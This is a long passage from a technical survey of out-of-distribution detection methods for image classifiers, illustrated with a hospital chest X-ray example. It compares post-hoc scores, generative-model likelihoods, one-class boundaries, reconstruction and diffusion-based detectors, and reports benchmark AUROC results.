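When Liznerski and colleagues trained with a single outlier, the choice of image mattered greatly. They searched for the images that gave the best and worst test results on ten ImageNet classes. The classifier's average AUROC was 0.755 with the best outlier and 0.263 with the worst. With the worst one, it usually ranked anomalies as more normal than normal images, much as the one-dimensional classifier scores $-4$ as more normal than 0. An engineer could not run this search, because it uses the test anomalies.

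They also tested a method that is less exposed to this failure, hypersphere classification. It trains a network $\phi$ to place normal images near a central point and outliers away from it, and gives an image the ID probability

$$e^{-\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2}.$$

An image far from the centre in any direction then counts as OOD, even if the training outliers were all on one side. In the one-dimensional example with $\phi(x)=x$, the ID probability at $-4$ is $e^{-16}$. The method isn't guaranteed to catch unfamiliar images, because a network could still learn to place them near the centre. With a single outlier, its average AUROC ranged from 0.392 to 0.793, and both ends of that range were higher than the ordinary classifier's. The ordinary classifier overtook the method at about 8 random outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet.

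A few random photographs are not enough for every problem. Both methods needed more outliers to do well when Liznerski and colleagues combined all but one of the classes into the normal data, which is closer to the situation of a classifier with many task classes. Random photographs were also of little use for finding defects in manufactured objects such as screws and bottles. Even with the full set of outliers, the in/out classifier had an AUROC of 0.66 and hypersphere classification about 0.70, while a leading method that used a pre-trained network reached about 0.99. A scratched screw looks far more like a good screw than like a random photograph. Tuberculosis also looks far more like pneumonia than like a random photograph, so to detect it with an added OOD class, the hospital would probably need films of other lung diseases, much as Roy and colleagues used rare skin conditions.

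## Can a classifier trained only on task classes detect OOD inputs?

Many hospitals have no films of other lung diseases to train on, only a classifier and its labelled training films. They can still build a task-based detector by adding a score and a threshold. The classifier computes its logits $z_k(x)$ as usual, and the system returns

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the class with the largest } z_k(x) & \text{if } S(x)<\lambda\\ \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x)\ge\lambda.\end{cases}$$

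Researchers call such scores post-hoc because they leave the trained network unchanged. To choose $\lambda$, the hospital can score ordinary films it kept out of training and pick the value that flags 5% of them. This sets the false-alarm rate, but the hit rate depends on outliers the hospital doesn't have.

### Four scores

Write $v(x)$ for the features of a film, $\mu_k$ for the average features of class $k$ in the training set, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within the classes. Four common scores are:

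| Score | Formula for $S(x)$ | What it takes as a sign of OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $-\max_k p_k(x)$ | no class has a high probability |
| Maximum logit | $-\max_k z_k(x)$ | no class has a large logit |
| Energy | $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}$ | all the logits are low |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | $\min_k\,(v(x)-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v(x)-\mu_k)$ | the features are far from every class average |

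The minus signs make a higher score mean "more likely OOD".

Suppose the X-ray classifier gives one film the logits (2, 1, 0) and another the logits (12, 11, 10). Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both films have a maximum probability of 0.665, and no softmax threshold can separate them. The energy, which is the negative log-sum-exp of the logits, is $-2.41$ for the first film and $-12.41$ for the second, so an energy threshold of $-5$ would flag the first and accept the second.

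Energy can also miss a difference that softmax picks up:

| Logits | Maximum probability | Maximum logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 2 | 2.41 |
| (12, 11, 10) | 0.665 | 12 | 12.41 |
| (10, 0, 0) | 1.000 | 10 | 10.00 |
| (8.9, 8.9, 8.9) | 0.333 | 8.9 | 10.00 |

The last two films have almost the same energy, although the classifier is certain about one and completely undecided about the other.

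Energy works only if ID films tend to produce larger logits than outliers do. The usual training loss does not directly require this, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. However, it is often true of trained networks.

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for the spread of the features. Suppose a class average is at (0, 0) and two features vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 2 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.1. A film at (4, 0) is two standard deviations from the average, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 4. A film at (0, 1) is closer in Euclidean distance, but it is ten standard deviations away, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 100.

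### How well do the scores work?

Zhang and colleagues tested all four scores on networks trained only on the task classes. The table gives the AUROC for near-OOD images, then for far-OOD images.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 / 0.911 | 0.811 / 0.797 | 0.765 / 0.896 |
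| Energy | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.587 / 0.694 | 0.554 / 0.743 |

A classifier with no outliers in its training data can often detect them much better than chance. Maximum logit and energy scores perform almost identically because the log-sum-exp used in the energy score exceeds the largest logit by only $-\log\max_k p_k$, which is close to zero whenever the classifier is confident.

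The Mahalanobis distance looks poor here, but its performance depends heavily on the network. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein count it among the most effective methods for ImageNet-scale problems and attribute its inconsistency to large differences in the lengths of the feature vectors. These differences violate the assumption that the features follow Gaussian distributions. Rescaling every feature vector to the same length reduces the problem.

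*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark that takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set, supports this. It compared 21 post-hoc scores on eight supervised networks. The rescaled distance or a close variant was the best score for six of the eight, though by small margins. Still, when the detectors accepted 95% of ID images, they also accepted most of the OOD images on every network.

### Do the scores answer the right question?

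Li and colleagues argue that a detector should estimate whether an input came from a different distribution, which neither softmax scores nor the Mahalanobis distance measures. Softmax scores measure label uncertainty, or doubt about which task class is right, so they can flag an ID film that is hard to diagnose. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an input's features are, so it can miss an outlier with ordinary features. In *Position* (2025), the conference version of the paper, Li, Lu and colleagues say there is no simple fix, because training a classifier only on ID classes does not require it to learn what sets other inputs apart. A cat-dog classifier may confidently call an airplane a cat if the airplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

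The criticism that these scores measure label uncertainty applies more to softmax than to energy or maximum logit. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) give the same softmax probabilities, but their energies and maximum logits each differ by 10. However, all three scores are computed from the features, so none of them can detect a difference that the features don't contain.

### When the features hide the difference

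Li and colleagues show how this can happen with a small network trained only on CIFAR-10 airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. To tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, a network needs only features that most animals share, and the features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the ID images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

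This is an extreme case, since the task had only three classes and the outlier closely resembled one of them. A network that distinguishes a thousand classes needs more varied features. But the hospital's classifier also has only three classes, and the features that distinguish pneumonia from healthy lungs and a collapsed lung may look much the same for tuberculosis as for pneumonia.

To measure the problem in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of four ImageNet classifiers to separate ID from OOD images. This "oracle" learns from labelled outliers, which a real detector wouldn't have, but it could not cleanly separate ImageNet from the harder OOD sets. They repeated the test with even larger networks, including the largest DINOv2 network, which was trained on an internet-scale image collection. The oracle trained on that network's features still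 had an AUROC below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from outside ImageNet's thousand classes.

Li and colleagues overstate slightly when they call the oracle's shortfall irreducible. The oracle is a linear classifier, which can miss differences that a more flexible one would find. It also uses only the features just before the logits, and earlier layers may hold information that later ones discard.

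### When irrelevant features drown out the difference

A detector can also fail when the features do contain the difference, because it has no information about which features separate outliers from ID inputs. Suppose there is one ID class with 2,048 independent features, and the outliers differ from it only by a shift of five standard deviations in one feature. A detector that used this feature alone would have an AUROC above 0.999. The squared Mahalanobis distance over all the features averages about 2,048 for ID inputs, with a standard deviation of 64, and the shift raises this average by only 25. Random variation in the other features therefore hides most of the shift, and a detector that used this distance would have an AUROC of about 0.61.

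Li and colleagues found a similar effect in real networks. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on ID and OOD features together. They then kept the number of directions, between 32 and 256, that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, one of the two network types tested, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

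A hospital could not do this without examples of the outliers, and directions that help detect one kind of outlier can hurt detection of another. In one of the transformers, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that set but worsened it on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

The covariance matrix doesn't solve the problem, because it describes how ID features vary, not what distinguishes outliers. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance of one ImageNet network's features with the identity matrix, which weights every direction equally. As they did so, the Gaussian model fit the ID features less and less well but became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD.

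### When doubt about the label misleads

ImageNet gives every image one label, but many of the images show several objects. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find images for which more than one label was correct. Classifiers were rightly more uncertain about these ID images than usual, and logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores could also wrongly flag a chest X-ray as OOD because it shows both pneumonia and a collapsed lung.

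A classifier can also make confident predictions on outliers. The logit-based scores did about as badly as random guessing on images of striped patterns, one of 47 categories in the Textures collection, though they did much better on the collection as a whole.

Average results across 14 networks and three OOD sets were also poor. The softmax score had an FPR95 of 66.5%, meaning it accepted 66.5% of OOD images when set to accept 95% of ID images. Maximum logit and energy were also above 60%.

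Whether one of Li and colleagues' results counts as a failure depends on the definition of OOD. They tested logit-based scores on BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution sentence pairs, the scores also accepted at least 95% of pairs from SNLI, a data set built from image captions. That is no better than chance, but it is a failure only under a task-agnostic definition. SNLI uses the same three labels, so a task-based detector *should* accept its pairs. The scores also accepted more than 80% of pairs from QNLI. This is harder to excuse because QNLI has a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

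An OOD score doesn't distinguish between kinds of shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared energy, Mahalanobis distance and related scores on several kinds of OOD input, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. Each score separated ID inputs well from every kind of OOD input, but its values for the different kinds overlapped heavily. If a pneumonia film from the new scanner and a tuberculosis film have the same energy, no energy threshold can accept the first and flag the second.

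### Are the detectors only finding mistakes?

If a score measures label uncertainty, it should do worse when the classifier gets the ID inputs wrong. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested this with 21 post-hoc scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. The table gives the AUROC for three of the scores. The last column shows how well each score separates correctly classified from misclassified ID images.

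| Score | OOD against correctly classified ID | OOD against misclassified ID | Misclassified against correctly classified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

The softmax score behaves much as Li and colleagues would predict. It detects the classifier's mistakes well but often confuses them with outliers. GRAM, which uses activation statistics from early to late layers, detects outliers about equally well whether or not the classifier is right about the ID images, but it is useless for finding mistakes. A detector that uses only a classifier trained on task classes can therefore do more than measure uncertainty about the label.

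However, GRAM is not a safe default. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, its AUROC on near-OOD images was only 0.617, compared with 0.760 for the softmax score. GRAM may have been better suited to Krumpl and colleagues' OOD sets, which also included handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic images.

In two studies, more accurate classifiers tended to be better OOD detectors, but this relationship weakened at high accuracy. Among Krumpl and colleagues' networks, detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of a network trained with the original method, and then declined slightly. In Li and colleagues' 54 networks of various designs, the softmax score's AUROC rose roughly in line with accuracy at first, but varied more above about 75% accuracy, at least on ImageNet-OOD.

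Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training methods that raise accuracy by compressing the features and narrowing the range of the logits, which makes ID and OOD inputs overlap more. Scores that depend on specific activation patterns declined the most. The combination of network and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. If the hospital retrains its classifier with a new method, it should test the detector again, even if the diagnoses have improved.

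### Combining scores, ensembles and scale

Combining scores could help, since a film with ordinary features might still have an uncertain label. Li and colleagues added the normalised softmax and Mahalanobis scores. The sum did better than either score alone for some networks on textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

Another approach is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is OOD. Disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to settle on one model. Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulate, even though outliers remain just as possible. They tested this by estimating the uncertainty in a final linear layer that distinguished airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection performance fell towards that of a single model.

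This argument is strongest for a single linear layer, because enough data will determine its weights. Whole networks can agree on all ID inputs and still disagree on others, so an ensemble might still be useful even with unlimited ID data.

Larger networks and more varied training data generally help, though progress on ImageNet-OOD is slow. Some of the apparent progress also comes from training on the outlier classes. The best networks in Li and colleagues' comparison were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. Their AUROC jumped, although their accuracy on the thousand ID classes hardly changed. Pretraining gave these networks examples of the "unseen" classes, so their results don't measure how well a classifier detects classes absent from its training data.

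### A response to Li and colleagues

Few papers seem to have answered Li and colleagues directly. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) supports the claim that detectors miss differences that a network's responses contain. Balachandran switched off parts of document and text classifiers in turn and recorded how each input's representation changed. Every setting used a class removed from the training data as the outliers. A linear classifier given labelled outliers measured how much of the difference was in these responses, while a Mahalanobis detector had to find it using only ID data.

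With memos as the missing class, the linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.985 and the detector 0.911. With scientific documents, the figures were 0.959 and 0.818. The gap was wider for newsgroup posts when the missing class was Mac hardware. The linear classifier reached 0.882, but every detector that used only ID data scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

The comparison is deliberately unequal: the linear classifier has labelled examples of the class it must find, so we shouldn't expect an ID-only detector to match it. An AUROC of 0.911 is still useful. Balachandran's results therefore fit both Li and colleagues' argument and the usual reply to it, that simple scores do well on many benchmarks. Simple scores often detect outliers using features learned for a task, but the Mac hardware posts show that neither good features nor good results elsewhere guarantee detection.

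### Choosing a different training task

The features a classifier learns depend on its training task, so a hospital could train a second classifier on another task just to detect outliers. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, the fetal-ultrasound study, tested this idea with about 9,000 images. The researchers trained each network to recognise either the anatomical plane, the scanner model, the image type or the mother's body-mass group. They combined each task with eight ways of measuring uncertainty and trained each combination five times, which gave 160 models.

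The best task depended on the kind of shift. In one test, the OOD images showed the same four planes as the training data but came from other sites, including African clinics with less advanced scanners. The scanner classifiers usually did best on these images, and the plane classifiers almost never did. In another test, the OOD images showed other parts of the anatomy. When these came from the same source as the training data, the plane classifiers were best by far. When they came from one of the other sites, the scanner classifiers were slightly better, perhaps because some of the images also differed in how operators had acquired them.

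So the clinically relevant task was a poor choice mainly for detecting covariate shift, which a task-based detector shouldn't flag anyway. It was clearly the right choice for the one semantic shift with no change of source. But a hospital that wants to flag every film from its new scanner might do better with a classifier trained to recognise scanners than with one trained to diagnose disease.

The plane classifiers were less accurate on images from the other sites, so the researchers also tested which uncertainty measures were best for deciding when to withhold a prediction. The plane classifiers' own uncertainty generally worked better than the scanner classifiers', even on images from the other sites. The scanner classifiers were better at recognising that an image came from another site, but the plane classifiers could still label many of those images correctly.

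## How do task-agnostic detectors work?

A hospital that wants to flag every film from its new scanner can train a model on its archived films, without using diagnoses or a classifier, and flag films that fit the model badly. Most task-agnostic detectors belong to one of four families, all of which can work with ID data alone.

| Family | What it learns from the training inputs | OOD score |
|---|---|---|
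| Density estimation | a probability density over inputs | negative log density |
| One-class boundary | a compact region that holds most of the inputs | distance from the region's centre |
| Reconstruction | how to rebuild inputs from compressed or noisy versions | difference between an input and its rebuilt version |
| Feature distance | where the inputs lie in another network's features | distance to the nearest training inputs |

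### Density estimation

In 1994 Bishop estimated the density of inputs that had only 12 dimensions, as Erdil and colleagues recount. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, and researchers now use deep generative models to estimate densities of that size. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the predictions together. A flow model such as Glow uses an invertible function $f$ to turn images into normally distributed numbers, so that

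$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is large when $f(x)$ is near the centre of the normal distribution. The second accounts for how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Researchers usually report the result in bits per dimension, $-\frac1d\log_2 p(x)$ for an image with $d$ dimensions, so a lower number means a higher density.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* trained a small Glow model on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, while house numbers from SVHN, a dataset the model was not trained on, averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 dimensions, the gap of 1.07 bits adds up to about 3,300 bits. A typical house number therefore had about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, so a detector that flags low-density images would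 flag the photographs first.

PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder (another type of generative model) had the same problem. So did models trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. The effect ran in only one direction, though, as a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density than house numbers.

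The paper's explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Their average pixel values are similar, but SVHN's pixels vary less, with about 82% of CIFAR-10's total variance. This is like the earlier example of a narrow normal distribution inside a wider one, but in thousands of dimensions. Suppose that ID pixels were independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and that outlier pixels were the same except for a variance of 0.82. An image's log density under the ID distribution falls as the sum of its squared pixel values rises. That sum averages 3,072 for ID images, with a standard deviation of 78, and about 2,520 for outliers, so almost every outlier would have a higher density than almost every ID image.

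Real pixels are not independent, so this exaggerates the effect. But the researchers confirmed its direction by moving every pixel closer to middle grey, which raised the density of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. They also derived an approximation for flows whose stretching term is the same for every image, and it predicts a higher density for SVHN whatever the model's parameters.

### Input complexity

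*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) argues that likelihood-based generative models give high densities to simple images. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the highest densities to images of a single colour, followed by drawings and digits on plain backgrounds, and the lowest to random noise.

To test whether a model assigns higher density to simpler images, researchers took random noise and replaced blocks of pixels with their average, using larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour. The density rose steadily. They concluded that the images' decreasing complexity was responsible, since only the block size had changed. But averaging random pixels also reduces their variance (to a quarter for two-by-two blocks), so lower variance could explain the result just as well.

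The second piece of evidence is the correlation between an image's complexity and its log-likelihood. Complexity is measured by the size $L(x)$ of the image after lossless compression, in bits per dimension. Across 12 data sets, the correlation was below $-0.9$ for models trained on CIFAR-10. The compressed size alone would therefore have detected outliers about as well as the generative model.

Their correction subtracts the compressed size:

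$$S(x)=-\frac1d\log_2 p(x)-L(x).$$

Suppose a compressor needs 2.0 bits per dimension for a house number and 4.5 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. With the average densities above, the scores are $2.39-2.0=0.39$ and $3.46-4.5=-1.04$, so the house number now looks more OOD.

A compressor also defines a probability distribution, $p_0(x)=2^{-dL(x)}$, which gives simple images a high probability. The score is therefore the logarithm of $p_0(x)/p(x)$, divided by $d$. The ratio $p_0(x)/p(x)$ is the ideal detector's likelihood ratio with $p_0$ in place of $p_{\text{out}}$.

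The table gives the AUROC for separating each set of images from CIFAR-10's training images, before and after the correction. PixelCNN++ is an improved PixelCNN.

| Images | Glow, density | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
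| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10, held out | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction reverses the result on simple images but helps little on CIFAR-100, whose photographs differ from CIFAR-10's only in their subjects. Even the 0.736 for Glow overstates how well the method works, because the corrected Glow score gives 0.618 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images in the last row, where it should give 0.5. The corrected score therefore partly detects whether the model saw the image in training.

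Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, instead use the typicality test described earlier. The test works well in the example with independent pixels, because the outliers' sum of 2,520 is seven standard deviations below the ID average. It also detected the OOD images in several of the difficult cases, but Serrà and colleagues point out that it works on batches of inputs of the same type, while a hospital may need a decision on a single film.

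### Background statistics

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attribute the failures of likelihood-based detection to the parts of an input that carry little meaning. They assume that an input consists of a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, generated independently, so that $p(x)=p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. Most pixels in a picture of a digit are black background, so the background term dominates the product. For a PixelCNN++ model trained on images of clothing, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels.

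The background can be cancelled by training a second model, $p_0$, on copies of the training data in which a random share of the pixels, usually 10% to 20%, is replaced with other values. This should destroy shapes while preserving the general background statistics. The OOD score is $\log p_0(x)-\log p(x)$, where $p$ is the model trained on the unaltered data. If both models describe the background equally well, the background doesn't affect the score.

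The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 on handwritten digits with clothing as the ID data, and from 0.095 to 0.931 on house numbers with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The researchers chose the settings using other outliers, such as grey versions of CIFAR-10 images, so the method did use some OOD data.

They also tested it on DNA from bacteria, which is closer to a real use. The ID data were fragments from ten known classes of bacteria, and the outliers came from classes discovered after 2016. Here the likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, a general property of a genome. The correction raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755. New classes were easier to detect when they were genetically further from the known ones. (The target in this experiment was task-based, since an unknown class of bacteria counted as OOD, but the detector used no class labels.)

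One of their comparisons suggests that the theory behind the ratio doesn't fully explain its success. A perfect classifier trained to separate original pictures from altered ones would learn the same ratio, yet their classifier had an AUROC of only 0.455 on the digits. The digits belong to neither of its training sets, so a model's output on them depends on how it extrapolates, and two methods with the same ideal solution can extrapolate very differently.

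Variance, complexity and background are hard to tell apart as explanations, because a picture with a large black background is also easy to compress and often has low variance. All three explanations imply that pixel densities mostly reflect low-level properties. A better density model doesn't necessarily detect outliers better. Li and colleagues trained flow models of several sizes on photographs of celebrities, and the models that gave held-out celebrity photographs higher likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution.

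### One-class boundaries

A one-class method finds a boundary around the training data without estimating its density. Support vector data description (SVDD) finds the smallest hypersphere that encloses the data in a feature space. A one-class support vector machine uses a flat boundary instead. *Semi-supervised anomaly detection algorithm based on KL divergence (SAD-KL)* (2022) notes that neither method scales well to large data sets.

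Deep SVDD trains a neural network $\phi$, with weights $W$, to move the training data close to a fixed centre $c$:

$$\min_W\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert W^l\rVert_F^2.$$

The first term is the average squared distance of the $n$ training films from the centre. The second, scaled by $\lambda$, adds up the squared weights of all $L$ layers to discourage large weights. The OOD score of a new film $x$ is $\lVert\phi(x;W)-c\rVert^2$.

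Deep SAD adds $m$ labelled examples $\tilde{x}_j$, with $\tilde{y}_j=1$ for a normal one and $\tilde{y}_j=-1$ for an outlier. In the form given by *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021), which applies it to radar data, the objective is

$$\min_W\ \frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i;W)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\eta}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Bigl(\lVert\phi(\tilde{x}_j;W)-c\rVert^2\Bigr)^{\tilde{y}_j}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert W^l\rVert_F^2.$$

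The exponent inverts the squared distance for outliers. A labelled outlier at a distance of 0.1 from the centre contributes $1/0.01=100$ to the objective before weighting, while one at a distance of 2 contributes 0.25. Training therefore pushes known outliers away from the centre, and $\eta$ controls how strongly. With $m=0$, the objective reduces to Deep SVDD. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) notes that the two methods score new inputs in the same way after training.

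*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* interprets the objective in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The features of normal inputs should have low entropy, and those of outliers high entropy. The outliers don't have to resemble each other, which suits a hospital where one outlier is an image of a knee and the next is a film showing a rare disease.

A network could reduce the average distance in the Deep SVDD objective to zero by mapping every possible image to the centre, but every OOD score would then be zero too. Deep SAD reduces this risk by first training the network as the encoder of an autoencoder, so that its features start out containing plenty of information about the image. *ESAD* (2020) argues that the two training stages are necessary because their goals conflict. The first stage preserves information, while the second discards some of it as it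 compresses the normal data.

Even with this precaution, the objective controls distances only for the training films. It does not require a tuberculosis film to be far from the centre unless the hospital has labelled similar films as outliers. If unlabelled effusion films remain in the archive, training pulls them towards the centre with everything else.

The hospital could also use the labelled normal examples to bring the detector closer to the task-based definition, at least for the new scanner. If it included pneumonia films from that scanner with $\tilde{y}_j=1$, training would pull them towards the centre.

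### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses each film $x$ through a narrow middle layer and rebuilds it as $r(x)$, and the OOD score is usually the reconstruction error $\lVert x-r(x)\rVert^2$. Training teaches the network to rebuild familiar films well, but doesn't ensure that unfamiliar films get a high score. A network with a wide middle layer may copy almost any film, including a knee film, while one with a very narrow layer blurs ordinary chest films too.

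Erdil and colleagues found this problem in brain scans. They trained an autoencoder on MRI scans from Caltech, and it reconstructed scans from other sources equally well. A detector that compares the autoencoder's internal features for a scan and its reconstruction had an AUROC of only 0.524 on scans from Stanford. Similarly, a network trained to recognise how far an image had been rotated was right about 75% of the time on both familiar and unfamiliar scans.

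Small abnormalities are also hard to detect because they barely change the average error. Suppose a film has 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and an average squared error of 0.010 per pixel. A lesion of 30 by 30 pixels with five times the usual error raises the film's average only to 0.010036. A harmless difference in contrast that increases the error by 10% everywhere raises the average to 0.011, an increase almost 30 times as large.

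One remedy is to keep a map of the errors instead of averaging them. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging*, a survey of 149 studies, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish detectors that assess whole images from those that produce such maps to locate lesions. They list reconstruction bias and differences between medical centres among the field's main challenges.

### Diffusion models

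A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To score an image, a detector can add noise to it, use the model to remove the noise, and measure how much the result differs from the original. The noise serves the same purpose as an autoencoder's narrow layer. Adding more noise hides more of the image, so the model has to fill in more from what it learned in training.

*Beyond Penalization* (2026) used the error from a single denoising step to detect OOD data on three tabular benchmarks, and matched or beat the other methods it tested. But Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) report in *DUO* that diffusion models may reconstruct OOD images as well as ID ones, or even better. Their detector adds a second score, based on the sensitivity of the model's internal features, and they report an average AUROC about 6 percentage points above the strongest earlier methods.

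Diffusion models can also provide likelihoods, but these have the same weaknesses as the likelihoods from earlier models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that input complexity strongly affected them and proposed another likelihood ratio to correct for it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) makes the same criticism of exact diffusion likelihoods. Li and colleagues tried to detect OOD images using the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, but this failed.

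The CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal has also appeared in diffusion models. A diffusion model predicts the noise in an image, and some detectors treat large predictions as a sign that the image is OOD. *EigenScore* (2025) shows that these predictions were smaller for SVHN's house numbers than for the CIFAR-10 images the model had trained on. It proposes a score based on the covariance of the denoised image, which is roughly the model's uncertainty about what the clean image looks like.

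*SCOPED* (Barkley, 2025) combines the size of the model's score function (the gradient of the log density) with its curvature into one number, then estimates how that number is distributed over ID images. It can flag both unusually low and unusually high values, so it doesn't have to choose a direction in advance. It comes close to the accuracy of the strongest diffusion detectors with about a tenth as many passes through the model as earlier methods. Like any typicality test, it can't separate outliers from ID images when their values are ordinary.

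### Distance in features learned without the task's labels

The fourth family borrows its features from a network that has already learned from a large collection of images. DINOv2 is a common choice because it learns from images without class labels. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a typical detector, which keeps DINOv2 fixed and divides each image into patches. It stores the features of every patch from a few normal images in a memory bank $\mathcal{M}$. A new patch with features $p$ gets the score

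$$d(p)=\min_{q\in\mathcal{M}}\bigl(1-\cos(p,q)\bigr),$$

where $\cos(p,q)$ is 1 if the two feature vectors point in the same direction. A film with one strange patch then stands out on the map even if the rest of it is ordinary, so a small lesion isn't averaged away.

Pre-trained features have given some of the best recent results. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several pre-trained networks without adjusting them to the ID data. DINOv2 with a nearest-neighbour score did much better than the others. Training DINOv2 further on ImageNet's thousand classes made it worse on three of four OOD sets. We would expect this if learning a task removes information that separates outliers. However, DINOv2's training images may include some of the "unseen" classes, as ImageNet-21K did.

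Density estimation also works better on features from pre-trained networks than on pixels. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) trained a diffusion model on such features and reached an average AUROC of 0.964 with a vision transformer and ImageNet as the ID data. Low-level pixel statistics therefore explain at least part of the earlier failures. But this version used class labels to train the transformer and to estimate the densities, and the method did not work well with features from convolutional networks.

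*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* concludes from earlier studies that no single score works well for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs.

### Task-agnostic methods that use a task network

The methods of Erdil et al. and Dua et al. don't need class labels themselves, but they use features from a network trained for a task.

Erdil and colleagues estimate a separate density for every channel in every layer of the network. A channel is one grid of feature values, and its average over a film gives a single number, $f_{lc}(x)$ for channel $c$ of layer $l$. The estimated density is high if many of the $N$ stored training images have similar numbers:

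$$\hat{p}_{lc}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(f_{lc}(x)-f_{lc}(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sigma_{lc}^2}\right).$$

The width $\sigma_{lc}$ determines how close a number must be to the stored values to count as similar. Suppose the stored values are 2.0, 2.1 and 2.3 and the width is 0.5. A new film with a value of 2.2 scores about 0.92, and one with a value of 4 scores almost zero.

The final confidence score is a weighted sum of the channel scores, and a low score indicates that the input is OOD. To set the weights, the researchers create artificial outliers by altering the training images in the direction that most increases the network's error on its task. They then train a simple classifier to separate the original images from the altered ones.

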